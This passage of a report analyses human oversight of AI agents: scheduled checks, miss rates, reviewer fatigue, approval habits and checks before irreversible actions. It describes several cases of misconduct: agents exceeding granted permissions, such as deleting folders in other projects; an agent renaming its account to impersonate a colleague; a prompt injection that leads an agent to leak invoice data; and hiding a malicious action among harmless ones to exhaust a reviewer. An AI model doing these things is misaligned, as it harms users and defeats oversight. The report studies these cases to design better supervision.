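Fan-out is also an average, and several agents may need the user at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of a single robot that ten robots would occupy one operator between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waits. In a standard queueing model with a fan-out of four and randomly varying running and review times, a user with four agents is busy only 79% of the time, yet each agent spends about a fifth of its time waiting while the user reviews other agents' work, which adds to its response time.

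### How many agents people run

Waiting also leads developers to start another agent. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers with extensive experience running coding agents in parallel. The developers typically started another session while waiting for something to finish. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions at once, and the most anyone had run on their own machine was eight. One developer who ran five or six described being "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", and had probably reached their fan-out.

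The same team built a planning tool and dashboard for supervising several agents and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. With the tool, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak. They reported that tracking agents took less effort and that they switched contexts less, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. A dashboard can shorten response time by showing which agent needs attention, but the user still has to read the code to judge it.

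Most people run fewer agents than these developers. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that 84% of users never had more than two agents active at once, based on a vendor's data on Claude Code sessions over 30 days. Habit and return time may each explain some of this. If each return takes 30 seconds, the image-editing example gives a fan-out of about two for checks every four or eight steps.

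Running several agents may save time overall. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven technical staff at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time people actually spent, depending on the person. Running more agents at once may have contributed to the larger savings. The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

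The time a person spends on each task is harder to measure when they run several agents at once. In an experiment with developers, METR (2026) found its measurements of time per task unreliable for those who worked this way. The same problem affects any estimate of confirmation time from usage records. If a user opens one agent's window, answers a question from another and then comes back, the record may show a two-minute check that took ten seconds of attention.

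## Did scheduled checks save time when people tried them?

Zhou and colleagues tested their model in an experiment with 48 people, and scheduled checks shortened tasks by 13.5% compared with reviewing only at the end. Each person worked under both policies in three simulated tasks. Most of the time saved was time people would have spent waiting for the agent. The time they spent checking and searching seems to have gone up slightly.

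### How the experiment worked

Participants read a description of the task and the expected outcome, then watched a loading screen until the next check. At a check they could click through the agent's past actions, each with its screenshot. If they found a mistake, they marked the first wrong step, and the simulated agent reran everything from there.

The researchers planted an error near the start, middle or end of the task, using mistakes they had seen real agents make. The shopping agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item, the image editor selected the wrong area and so couldn't remove an object, and the Overcooked player fetched a tomato instead of an onion. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and policies and the position of the error between participants so that practice or fatigue would not favor either policy.

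The solver chose the checks from the accuracies and step times below. All times are in seconds.

| Task | Steps | Accuracy | Step time | End-of-task review | Scheduled checks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping cart | 8 | 0.875 | 20 | 272.9 | 225.3 | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 0.91 | 10 | 233.3 | 215.9 | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 0.93 | 10 | 313.5 | 264.5 | 15.6% |
| Overall | | | | 264.7 | 228.9 | 13.5% |

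(The image-editing task had 12 steps here. The 16-step version in earlier examples comes from the paper's simulations.)

An agent with these accuracies would make an average of 1.0 to 1.1 errors per task, not counting failed corrections, so one planted error per run represents the average case fairly well. But about a third of its runs would contain no errors, and in those runs the extra checks would only have added time.

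The saving was statistically significant in each task, but the Overcooked figures are slightly inconsistent. The reported test implies 41 participants instead of 48, while the overall averages are correct only if Overcooked accounts for about half of the participants. Perhaps some runs were unusable. Giving the three tasks equal weight would raise the overall saving only to 13.9%, so the main result does not depend on this inconsistency.

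### Less waiting, more checking

Across both policies, the agent's execution took 78% of the time, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. Scheduled checks cut diagnosis time by 17% and what the paper calls redo time by 22%. The 22% must refer to all of the agent's running time, because rework alone averaged only about 50 seconds, and cutting that by 22% could not save 36 seconds per task.

Based on these percentages, the schedule saved about 48 seconds of running time and 4 seconds of diagnosis per task, and added about 17 seconds of confirmation. The user's own work therefore rose from roughly 48 seconds to 60. This was worthwhile for participants who had nothing else to do while the agent ran. A user who could have done other work during the wait would have got the result 36 seconds sooner, but would have had to give the task about 12 more seconds of attention.

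The time saved depended heavily on when the error came. Compared with reviewing only at the end, scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late. An early check prevents a long rerun only if the agent has already made a mistake. If the agent goes wrong near the end, the user finds the mistake just as soon in the final review, so the earlier checks only add time.

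The first-error model roughly predicts this pattern. If each run has one error and three roughly evenly spaced checks, and a check takes 10 seconds and an inspection takes 3, the model predicts savings of about 25% for early errors, 15% for middle ones and 2% for late ones. The actual saving for middle errors was well below 15%. Chance may explain part of the gap, since only about a third of the runs had their error in the middle.

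The model predicts the overall averages better. With the same assumptions, it predicts 266 seconds for end-of-task review and 226 for scheduled checks, very close to the 265 and 229 the researchers measured. This match supports the model less than it appears to, because the simulation fixed the running time of every step, and running time made up most of the total. The researchers also recalibrated the timing inputs during the study. A stricter test would have been to fix all the inputs in advance and then predict the times of new participants.

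The saving could be larger with real agents if mistakes tend to come early, as they did in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

### Would confirming every step have been faster?

The experiment did not include per-step confirmation, so it did not directly test whether that takes less time than reviewing at the end, but its timings allow an estimate.

With one error per run, a user who confirms every step checks once per step and once more after the correction, which averages 13 checks over the three tasks. The agent's running time, one inspection and one rerun add about 163 seconds. At 10 seconds per check, the total is 293 seconds, which is longer than either policy took in the experiment.

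A check on a single step probably takes less than 10 seconds. If participants who reviewed at the end made two checks per run, one before the correction and one after it, each check took about 12 seconds. Scheduled checks were 38% shorter on average, so they would have taken about 7 seconds. Both figures fit a model in which a check takes a fixed 5 or 6 seconds plus about half a second for each step under review.

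A check on one step would then take about 6 seconds, and confirming every step would take about 241 seconds in total, compared with 265 for end-of-task review and 229 for scheduled checks. Per-step confirmation and end-of-task review would take equally long if each check took a little under 8 seconds. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of checks, and people might also tire of confirming 13 times in four minutes. Still, per-step confirmation, which the experiment did not test, could quite possibly have been faster than end-of-task review, the researchers' baseline.

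There was no comparison with evenly or randomly spaced checks either, so the result supports having some checks along the way but doesn't show that the solver places them better than a simple rule would. The paper's simulations suggest that the difference would have been small anyway with steps this similar.

The setting also favored scheduled checks. Participants knew they were looking for errors, and the planted errors were clear. Real output can be harder to judge. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology company judged finished runs of an agent called Magentic-UI. During the study, the researchers realized that "insufficient" was a reasonable verdict for several of the results, alongside "correct" and "incorrect." A user who hesitates over such results will spend longer on each check, so the added time grows with the number of checks.

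The 48 participants came from one university, about two thirds used AI tools daily, and their tasks lasted about four minutes. So the experiment gives little guidance on an agent that runs for an hour while its user is in a meeting.

### What participants preferred

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks, 7 preferred to review at the end, and 2 had no preference. Most agreed that the checks saved time (71%) and made the task less mentally taxing (63%), and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

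The judgment about mental effort is surprising because the schedule seems to have given people more checking to do, but their comments suggest a reason. Diagnosis took little of the total time, but people disliked it disproportionately. One participant, faced with a wrong result and the whole history at once, felt confused because "I don't know which step to check". A model that counts only seconds gives a minute of searching the same weight as a minute of routine confirmation, although these participants evidently found searching worse.

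Participants also wanted the number of checks to depend on factors the solver does not take into account. One compared the agent to a new employee and wanted to see its intermediate work until it had done the job right several times. Another wanted more checks for planning a trip than for adding groceries to a cart. This second preference conflicts with the model because the shopping agent had the lowest accuracy of the three, so the solver schedules frequent checks for a task that many participants considered trivial.

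People can prefer a form of supervision that doesn't improve their results. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 37 people supervised replayed agent runs, with and without a system that offered checkpoints they could return to. They rated their control over recovery higher with the checkpoints (5.56 against 4.63), but the final result passed in 18 of the 35 scored cases under both conditions. The replays kept the agent's behavior the same in both, which makes the comparison of interfaces fair, but the study did not vary how often people checked.

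Outside the lab, people may also have less patience with interruptions. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyzes posts by users of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. One user complained that the agent kept asking permission for things they had already told it to do. Another never saw the approval windows and had to keep a browser open to authorize each step by hand. A third set one rule for an outreach campaign, "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise left the agent alone.

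These individual complaints about permission requests don't show how much time anyone lost. But they suggest a difference from the experiment, where participants were already at the screen when each check arrived.

### Trials of other kinds of supervision

No one seems to have published a replication of the 48-person experiment, or a trial that varies the number of checks with a live agent. Two other studies are similar enough to be useful.

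*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested step-by-step approval with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. The agent handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Half of the participants approved or changed each action before the agent took it, and could have the agent repeat a step if they disliked the result. For the other half, the agent carried out its plan without their involvement. About half of each group could edit the plan beforehand.

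Approving each step barely improved the results. Among people who could not edit the plan, 53% of tasks were completed correctly with approval and 54% without it. Among those who could, 58% were completed correctly with approval and 50% without it, excluding tasks in which the edits made the plan worse. The researchers found a significant gain in only one of the six tasks, a trip to Japan for which the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approval raised the rate of correct results on that task from about 5% to 23%, so most people still accepted a wrong itinerary.

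A task with two currency exchanges shows another limit of checking step by step. The agent's plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Nobody who worked from the unedited plan got a correct result, whether or not they approved each action. A user can confirm every step correctly and still not notice that one is missing. Comparing the finished work with the original request is a better way to find such an omission, so a final review is useful even to users who have checked every step.

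People in the automatic group had no chance to repair the outcome, so the study did not quite compare per-step confirmation with end-of-task review. That should have made approval look better, which makes its small effect more striking. The study does not report time per task, but approval increased participants' reported effort. The study was planned to last 30 minutes, but participants who both edited plans and approved steps took long enough that the researchers paid them for an extra 10.

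In the second study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised an agent on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the user. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan. But once such an action was visible on the screen, these strategies did not improve people's success at stopping or correcting it to the same degree. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that a decision was needed. A scheduled check can bring the user to the screen at the right time, but the time it saves depends on the user noticing the mistake.

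## What happens to the comparison when people miss errors?

The time models assume that users notice every mistake they check for. Under that assumption, a user in the 16-step image-editing example spends 196 seconds when confirming every step and 187 seconds when reviewing only at the end. If the user notices no mistakes, the times fall to 160 and 10 seconds, and the picture is equally bad either way. End-of-task review looks much faster in this case because unnoticed mistakes take no time to repair, so a fair comparison must also include the chance that the final result is wrong.

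### Accepting a wrong step

Zhao and colleagues give this chance for a user who checks every step. Let *μ* be the miss rate, which is the chance that a check accepts a wrong step, and let *φ* be the false rejection rate, the chance that it rejects a right one. After a rejection, the agent tries the step again. An attempt is right and passes the check with probability *p*(1 − *φ*). It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*μ*. If *s* is the sum of the two, then

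chance that an accepted step is wrong: *q* = (1 − *p*)*μ* / *s*

average attempts per step: 1/*s*

An accepted mistake spoils every step after it, so the final result is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. The formulas assume that attempts are independent and that *p*, *μ* and *φ* stay constant throughout the task.

The table applies them to 16 steps, with an agent that gets 5% of steps wrong and a user who rejects 5% of correct steps.

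| Errors missed | Accepted steps that are wrong | Attempts per step | Task ends wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.11 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.10 | 8% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 1.09 | 23% |
| 60% | 3.2% | 1.07 | 41% |
| 80% | 4.2% | 1.06 | 50% |
| No checks | 5.0% | 1.00 | 56% |

If the user misses 30% of errors, the checks still prevent more than half of the failures. At a miss rate of 80%, they prevent very few, and the user has to make 17 of them. At 95%, they would be useless, because the user would accept right and wrong steps equally often.

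The share of attempts the user approves, *s*, hardly changes down the table. A perfect checker approves 90% of attempts, and one who misses 80% of errors approves 94%. A high approval rate can therefore come from careful users and a good agent, or from users who no longer read the prompts.

If each step were checked twice and the checks were independent, each with a miss rate of 30%, the chance of a wrong result would fall from 23% to 8%. But the same person looking again may well overlook the same errors. Wang and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on how many of the first check's misses the second also misses. If it misses them all, the chance of a wrong result stays at 23%.

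### The same standard for end-of-task review

A user who checks only the finished result can miss errors too. If the agent restarts after every rejection, the formulas above still apply, with the whole task treated as one step that has an accuracy of 0.95^16, or 0.44. The task then ends wrong 29% of the time if the final check misses 30% of bad results, and 52% of the time if it misses 80%. These error rates are slightly higher than when the user confirms every step, because each restart discards correct steps and gives the agent new chances to make a mistake that the user misses.

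If the agent goes back only to the first error, even this difference disappears. Each time a step fails, one check has to catch it. Under per-step confirmation, that check comes immediately, and under end-of-task review it comes when the task is finished. Either way, the user catches the failure with probability 1 − *μ*, and the number of failures to catch doesn't depend on when the checks happen. If false rejections cost only time, the result is right with probability

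[*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*μ*)]^*N*

under both policies and every schedule in between. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues state this, but it follows from combining their assumptions. With a 30% miss rate, the example ends wrong 22% of the time, wherever the checks are.

The choice of policy therefore affects reliability only if it changes the miss rate. We need to know whether people catch a larger share of mistakes in many small checks or in one big one.

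Extra checks could help even at the same miss rate, because an item missing from a shopping cart is still missing at the next check. If the user looked over the whole cart every time, and each look independently missed 30% of errors, only about 2% of tasks would end wrong. Zhou and colleagues rule this out by assuming that users never go back past a verified step. Real users probably do sometimes, but their second look is unlikely to be independent of their first.

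### When each check makes the next less careful

People may also get less careful the more they have to check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for a guard, a program that decides which of a coding agent's actions to send to a human reviewer and which to let run.

The guard's scores are real measurements. Turan labeled 125 actions, chosen to be difficult, as safe (42), needing approval (52) or forbidden (31). Fixed rules and Anthropic's Haiku model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the guard sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by sending the reviewer nearly all the safe ones as well.

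The reviewer is simulated. After *ℓ* reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and never falls below 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that floor at the 65th review.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
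|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing every action lets through more danger than reviewing about two thirds of them. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of safe actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. A guard that sends only 26% resists the attack until there are about 100 harmless actions. With enough of them, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time against either guard.

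Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from an assumed fatigue curve, not from observing people. Even the evidence on how much reviewers disagree about risk comes from three language-model personas. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), so the labels the percentages are based on are open to dispute too.

The result also depends on how the guard chooses which actions to leave unreviewed. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so if the guard chose at random and danger were spread evenly, reviewing everything would be best. Reviewing less helps only because the actions the guard leaves out are mostly safe, which saves the reviewer's attention for the others.

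With checkpoints, unlike with a guard, the user still reviews every step, but later and together with other steps. This strengthens the case for fewer checks. Suppose a user supervises ten 16-step tasks in a row, the agent gets 5% of steps wrong, and the user tires according to Turan's curve with a capacity of 25. By the tenth task, a user who confirms every step is missing 80% of errors, and the task ends wrong about 48% of the time. With a check every four steps, it ends wrong about 29% of the time. A user who reviews only at the end of each task has made fewer than 20 checks by then and still catches every error.

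That comparison unfairly favors end-of-task review, because it treats reviewing 16 steps as no more tiring than reviewing one. If people tire from reading rather than from deciding, the schedules should tire them about equally.

### How many errors people catch

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how people assess finished work. Thirty-six participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one failed the automatic tests, and one passed them despite a defect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

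People missed the silent defect in 43 of 71 cases, or 61%. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Python beginners caught 17% of defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Catch rates varied even more with the defect itself, from 8% to 75% across the six tasks.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time presumably went into the repair. When they dealt with the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. This is a problem for the cost models, which treat confirmation time as fixed. Users can always confirm faster by checking less, and that would appear as a saving in the models.

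The study found no sign of fatigue. People caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. They were no less confident in the second round. Six tasks may be too few to tire anyone, and practice and feedback could have hidden any fatigue.

A recent failure may matter more than the number of checks. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. One success may therefore be enough to make people less vigilant, but the second figure comes from only six participants. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since they add up to 13 catches after a visible failure, while the overall rate reported for those cases implies 14.

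Better displays don't necessarily stop people from missing errors. In the final experiment of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, twelve people judged eight finished answers from a web agent, half of them wrong. For four answers, they had the ordinary record of actions and screenshots. For the other four, they also had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. With the new display, people took 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which is too small a change to mean much with twelve people.

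Judging from the reported figures, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was higher with the new display only because participants rejected no right answers, compared with two with the old one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement contributed to this increase, since they appeared whenever the agent assessed a requirement as met, even if the assessment was wrong.

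Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied approval before an action in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

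Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, made 12 decisions each, or 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
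| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface states what the action would do in light of earlier steps, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. Organizing it brought a further reduction of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so this further improvement may not be real.

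If we put these rates into the formula for 16 steps with a 5% error rate, the task would end wrong 39% of the time with the short description, after nearly 5 minutes of checking. With the best interface, it would end wrong 21% of the time, after nearly 11 minutes. These percentages are only illustrative, because ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than these attacks. Still, an informed check takes about twice as long as a quick one here, which is a reason to make fewer of them.

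The three studies don't show that people are better at one kind of check than the other. The miss rates were 24% to 55% for proposed actions and 46% to 61% for finished work, but the tasks, mistakes and participants differed, and no study tested both kinds of check on the same errors.

### Approving out of habit

People know they are being watched in an experiment, but in their own work many approve an agent's actions without considering them. Before the study in *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Thirteen said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

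A standing permission granted in a moment of impatience stays in force afterward. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions by six developers and found 291 points at which the agent went beyond what the user had originally approved, such as deleting a folder in a different project. A standing permission for the tool would have stopped none of them, almost by definition, since the user is no longer asked, but the count shows how often agents exceeded the original approval. The researchers' own system, which limits each permission to certain folders, recipients or effects, caught 278 of the 291, judged by their own definition of a boundary.

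In the formula, choosing "Always Allow" for one kind of step sets the miss rate for those steps to 100% and their checking time to zero. This leaves them to end-of-task review, which can be sensible if the user does review the result. But a user who still gets prompts for other steps may believe they are supervising all of them.

Public reports of damage show the same habit. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the confirmation prompt gave the user too little information to decide (some cases involved both). People don't usually report sessions where nothing goes wrong, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm.

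### Which misses hurt which policy

Misses caused by habit or by too many requests mainly hurt per-step confirmation, and misses caused by not expecting an error probably do too. In the 16-step example with a 5% error rate, someone who confirms every step finds a mistake in one attempt out of 20, while someone who reviews at the end finds that 56% of first results are wrong. At least half of the cases in the experiments above were bad, which is much closer to what the person reviewing at the end sees. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. If they are right, the miss rates from such experiments are too low for per-step confirmation, and the gap grows as the agent improves.

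Per-step confirmation is also worse at catching mistakes that no single step reveals, as with the invoice file and the currency exchange that an agent skipped. When people had the full log, they approved 36% of the requests that were unsafe only because of earlier steps and 25% of those that were unsafe on their own. These groups are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

End-of-task review suffers more when there is too much to read. In the web-agent experiment, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. It is unclear how long a record has to be before this matters. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study who had the full log approved 33% of unsafe requests in 12-step workflows and 32% in shorter ones.

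Reviewing at the end is also less reliable when a mistake doesn't show in the result. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for the rest of the run. A user who looked only at the outcome would see that the code was missing but might never learn about the renamed account, which they could have caught immediately by confirming each step.

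False rejections add more time under per-step confirmation because the reviewer has more chances to make them. With the timings from the image-editing example and a 5% false rejection rate, needless reruns and second checks add about 17 seconds per task. Under end-of-task review, searching all 16 steps for an error that isn't there adds less than 3 seconds per task on average, because such searches are rare.

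The two kinds of check tend to miss different errors, so using both can help a lot. If step checks miss 30% of errors and a final comparison with the original request catches 70% of those, the 16-step task ends wrong 7% of the time instead of 22%.

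## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

The time models measure an error only by the time needed to find and repair it. That is reasonable when an agent fills a shopping cart, but not when it sends money, deletes a file without a backup or emails a stranger, because a user who finds the mistake afterward can't undo it.

Rework can even make things worse. Suppose an agent orders the wrong quantity at step 8 and pays at step 11, and the user reviews the order after step 16. In the first-error model, the agent goes back to step 8 and reruns everything from there, so it pays twice.

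### When it pays to ask first

For such actions the user has to decide before the agent acts. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong action that nobody can reverse, and *y* the value of one second of the user's time. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, the user spends *c* seconds and still approves a wrong action with probability *μ*, the miss rate, so the expected cost is *yc* + (1 − *p*)*μL*. Asking is cheaper when

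(1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*)*L* > *yc*

The left side is the chance that the action is wrong, times the chance that the user catches it, times the loss. (If the agent tries again after each refusal and the user checks every new attempt, the left side gains another factor of *p*, which hardly matters for a fairly accurate agent.)

An agent with an accuracy of 0.95 might swap an out-of-stock grocery item for another that costs 5 euros, or it might transfer 2,000 euros. We assume the user's time is worth 36 euros an hour, or one cent a second. For the check, we use the plain approval prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, which took people about 16 seconds and led them to refuse 45% of unsafe requests.

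| | Grocery swap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the action is wrong | €5 | €2,000 |
| Expected loss without asking | €0.25 | €100 |
| Average loss that asking prevents | €0.11 | €45 |
| Price of asking | €0.16 | €0.16 |
| Accuracy above which asking no longer pays | 0.93 | 0.9998 |

The agent should make the swap and ask about the transfer. At this accuracy, asking is worthwhile once the loss exceeds about 7 euros. With this prompt, users also refuse 8% of legitimate requests. If each wrongful refusal takes a minute to sort out, the break-even loss rises to about 9 euros.

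A somewhat less accurate agent should ask about the swap too. An agent should ask about the transfer even with the largest realistic gain in accuracy. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below the break-even point, the user would need to see more than 16,000 transfers without a mistake. Even if the user takes an hour to respond and we charge that hour at the full rate, asking about the transfer costs less than it saves.

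The rule does not contain *N*. A wrong transfer costs 2,000 euros whether the task has five steps or fifty, so the user can decide about each action separately, which is impossible with checkpoints in the time models. The steps just before the action still matter, because *p* applies only if all earlier work is correct. If the agent has taken ten unchecked steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that the transfer contains an error or depends on one is 43%, not 5%. The user then needs to check the earlier work as well as the request.

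### The same rule in factories

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed nearly the same rule for parts arriving at a factory. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than *k*₁/*k*₂, and no parts if it is lower. Here *k*₁ is the cost of inspecting a part, and *k*₂ is the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one. If 1 − *p* is the share of defective parts, this is the rule above for an inspector who misses nothing.

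Inspecting some of the parts is never cheaper than inspecting all or none, because the cost changes linearly with the share inspected. If *x* is that share, the cost per part is *xk*₁ + (1 − *x*)(1 − *p*)*k*₂, where *k*₁ is the cost of an inspection, *p* is the share of good parts and *k*₂ is the cost of missing a bad one. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tests circuits at 30 cents each, although only 15 in 100,000 are bad and a repair costs $30. Testing would break even if 1 in 100 were bad, so the tests waste nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In another, a department store can check a transaction for 25 cents, and correcting an error later costs $500. One transaction in a thousand is wrong, which is twice the break-even share, so the store should check them all.

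The rule applies when there is a single type of part, the factory tests every finished product, a product fails that test exactly when the part is bad, and replacement parts are available. Because the final test catches every bad part, *k*₂ is an ordinary repair cost. A bank transfer has no such test before the money leaves, so the same calculation must use a loss that may be much harder to determine.

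Deming also required the supplier's process to be in statistical control, meaning that defects vary only randomly around a stable rate. Papadakis, who analyzed several manufacturing cases in 1985, calls this assumption critical. In his cases, inspecting everything saved money where the rule recommended it, but several factories never improved enough to stop. An agent's error rate can shift abruptly after a model update or a website redesign, and a user who has stopped checking small purchases might not notice. Even where Deming's rule recommends no inspection, SPC for Excel advises inspecting enough parts to know the process is still in control.

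Other researchers extended the all-or-none result to production lines with many stages. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, let both the location and the amount of inspection vary. They found the sum of inspection and scrap costs is lowest at an extreme point, whether the factory has to meet a fixed quality level or pays in proportion to the number of defective items it ships. White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, considered batches in which the factory replaces every defective item it finds. Under certain conditions, the best plan at each stage is to inspect the whole batch or none of it.

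Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, distinguishes the two results by whether a factory can repair the defects. His own model allows both repairable and unrepairable defects at every stage. Its costs include repairs, work wasted on items already beyond repair, and defects that reach the customer. The cost of each inspection depends on where the previous one was, and the program finds the cheapest set of inspection points by solving a shortest-route problem, much as the solver for agents does. Trippi also mentions assemblies that are easy to test until the outer casing goes on and impossible to test afterward. Likewise, a check on an agent's irreversible step needs to come before the step.

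Trippi assumes perfect inspectors, but Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, allow inspectors to make mistakes. The best policy at a stage is usually still to inspect on one side of a single cutoff and not on the other, but they found exceptions. When checks are imperfect, a single cutoff is therefore a good approximation but not always optimal.

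### How thorough the check should be

Once a check is worthwhile, the user can still choose between a quick one and a thorough one. Anand and Singh give a rule for this in pipelines where each step may inherit an error from the step before. A stronger check pays if

extra cost ≤ *λ*(1 − *g*)*u* × (increase in catch rate)

where *λ* is the loss from a wrong output, *u* is the chance that the input is already wrong, and *g* is the chance that the step makes a new error. The factor 1 − *g* is there because removing an inherited error is useless if the step then fails anyway. Checks in this model catch only inherited errors, so even a perfect one leaves the output wrong with probability *g*.

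The one-step rule holds *u* fixed, but *u* falls when every step in a long chain gets the stronger check, because fewer errors reach each step. With *g* at 5%, raising the catch rate from 45% to 76% eventually cuts the share of wrong outputs from 10.5% to 6.5%. That is a gain of 4 percentage points, while the rule gives a gain of only 3.1 points. Anand and Singh warn against using the rule for such chains. They tested their formulas on simulated pipelines, which can confirm the algebra but not the catch rates of real checks.

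With an approval request, the user sees the proposed action as well as the work behind it, so 1 − *p* can replace (1 − *g*)*u*. Hossain and colleagues' interface, which is organized by consequence, took 17 seconds longer than the plain prompt and raised the share of unsafe requests that people refused from 45% to 76%. At an accuracy of 0.95, the extra time is worth spending when the loss is above about 11 euros. The agent should therefore act alone when the loss is below 7 euros, use the plain prompt between 7 and 11, and use the consequence-based interface above 11.

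Comparing each check only with the next stronger one can mislead. The prompt with exact details is better than the plain one only for losses above 12 euros, and at that point the consequence interface is already better than both. A user who keeps the plain prompt because exact details aren't worth adding can therefore overlook the consequence interface when it would be the better choice.

### Combining compulsory and scheduled checks

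Most steps in a typical task can be redone, and the time-minimizing schedule still makes sense for those. A sensible mixed policy requires approval before the few steps that could cause large, irreversible losses and uses the solver to place the other checks. The solver must then be constrained so that no stretch between checks runs past a compulsory one.

Requiring a check before an irreversible step can add little time. In the 16-step image-editing example, the best fixed schedule has a check every four steps and takes 106 seconds beyond the first run. Suppose step 11 publishes the picture, so the user must check the work after step 10. The best schedule then has checks after steps 5, 10, 13 and 16 and takes 109 seconds. It still needs only four checks because the others can be moved. If the irreversible step comes last, as with paying for a full cart, the user can do the final review before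 that step.

These figures assume that the reviewer checks the work so far and the proposed action together. If the agent shows only the request, the approval is in addition to the scheduled checks and may miss earlier errors. If a large share of steps needs approval, the mixed policy becomes per-step confirmation, and frequent requests can make the reviewer less attentive.

Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the redo term in the cost model to include money, emotional strain and risk. They also suggest compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. They have not implemented either change. In their experiment, 83% of participants agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors, but the simulated agent could redo every mistake, so the study didn't test irreversible ones.

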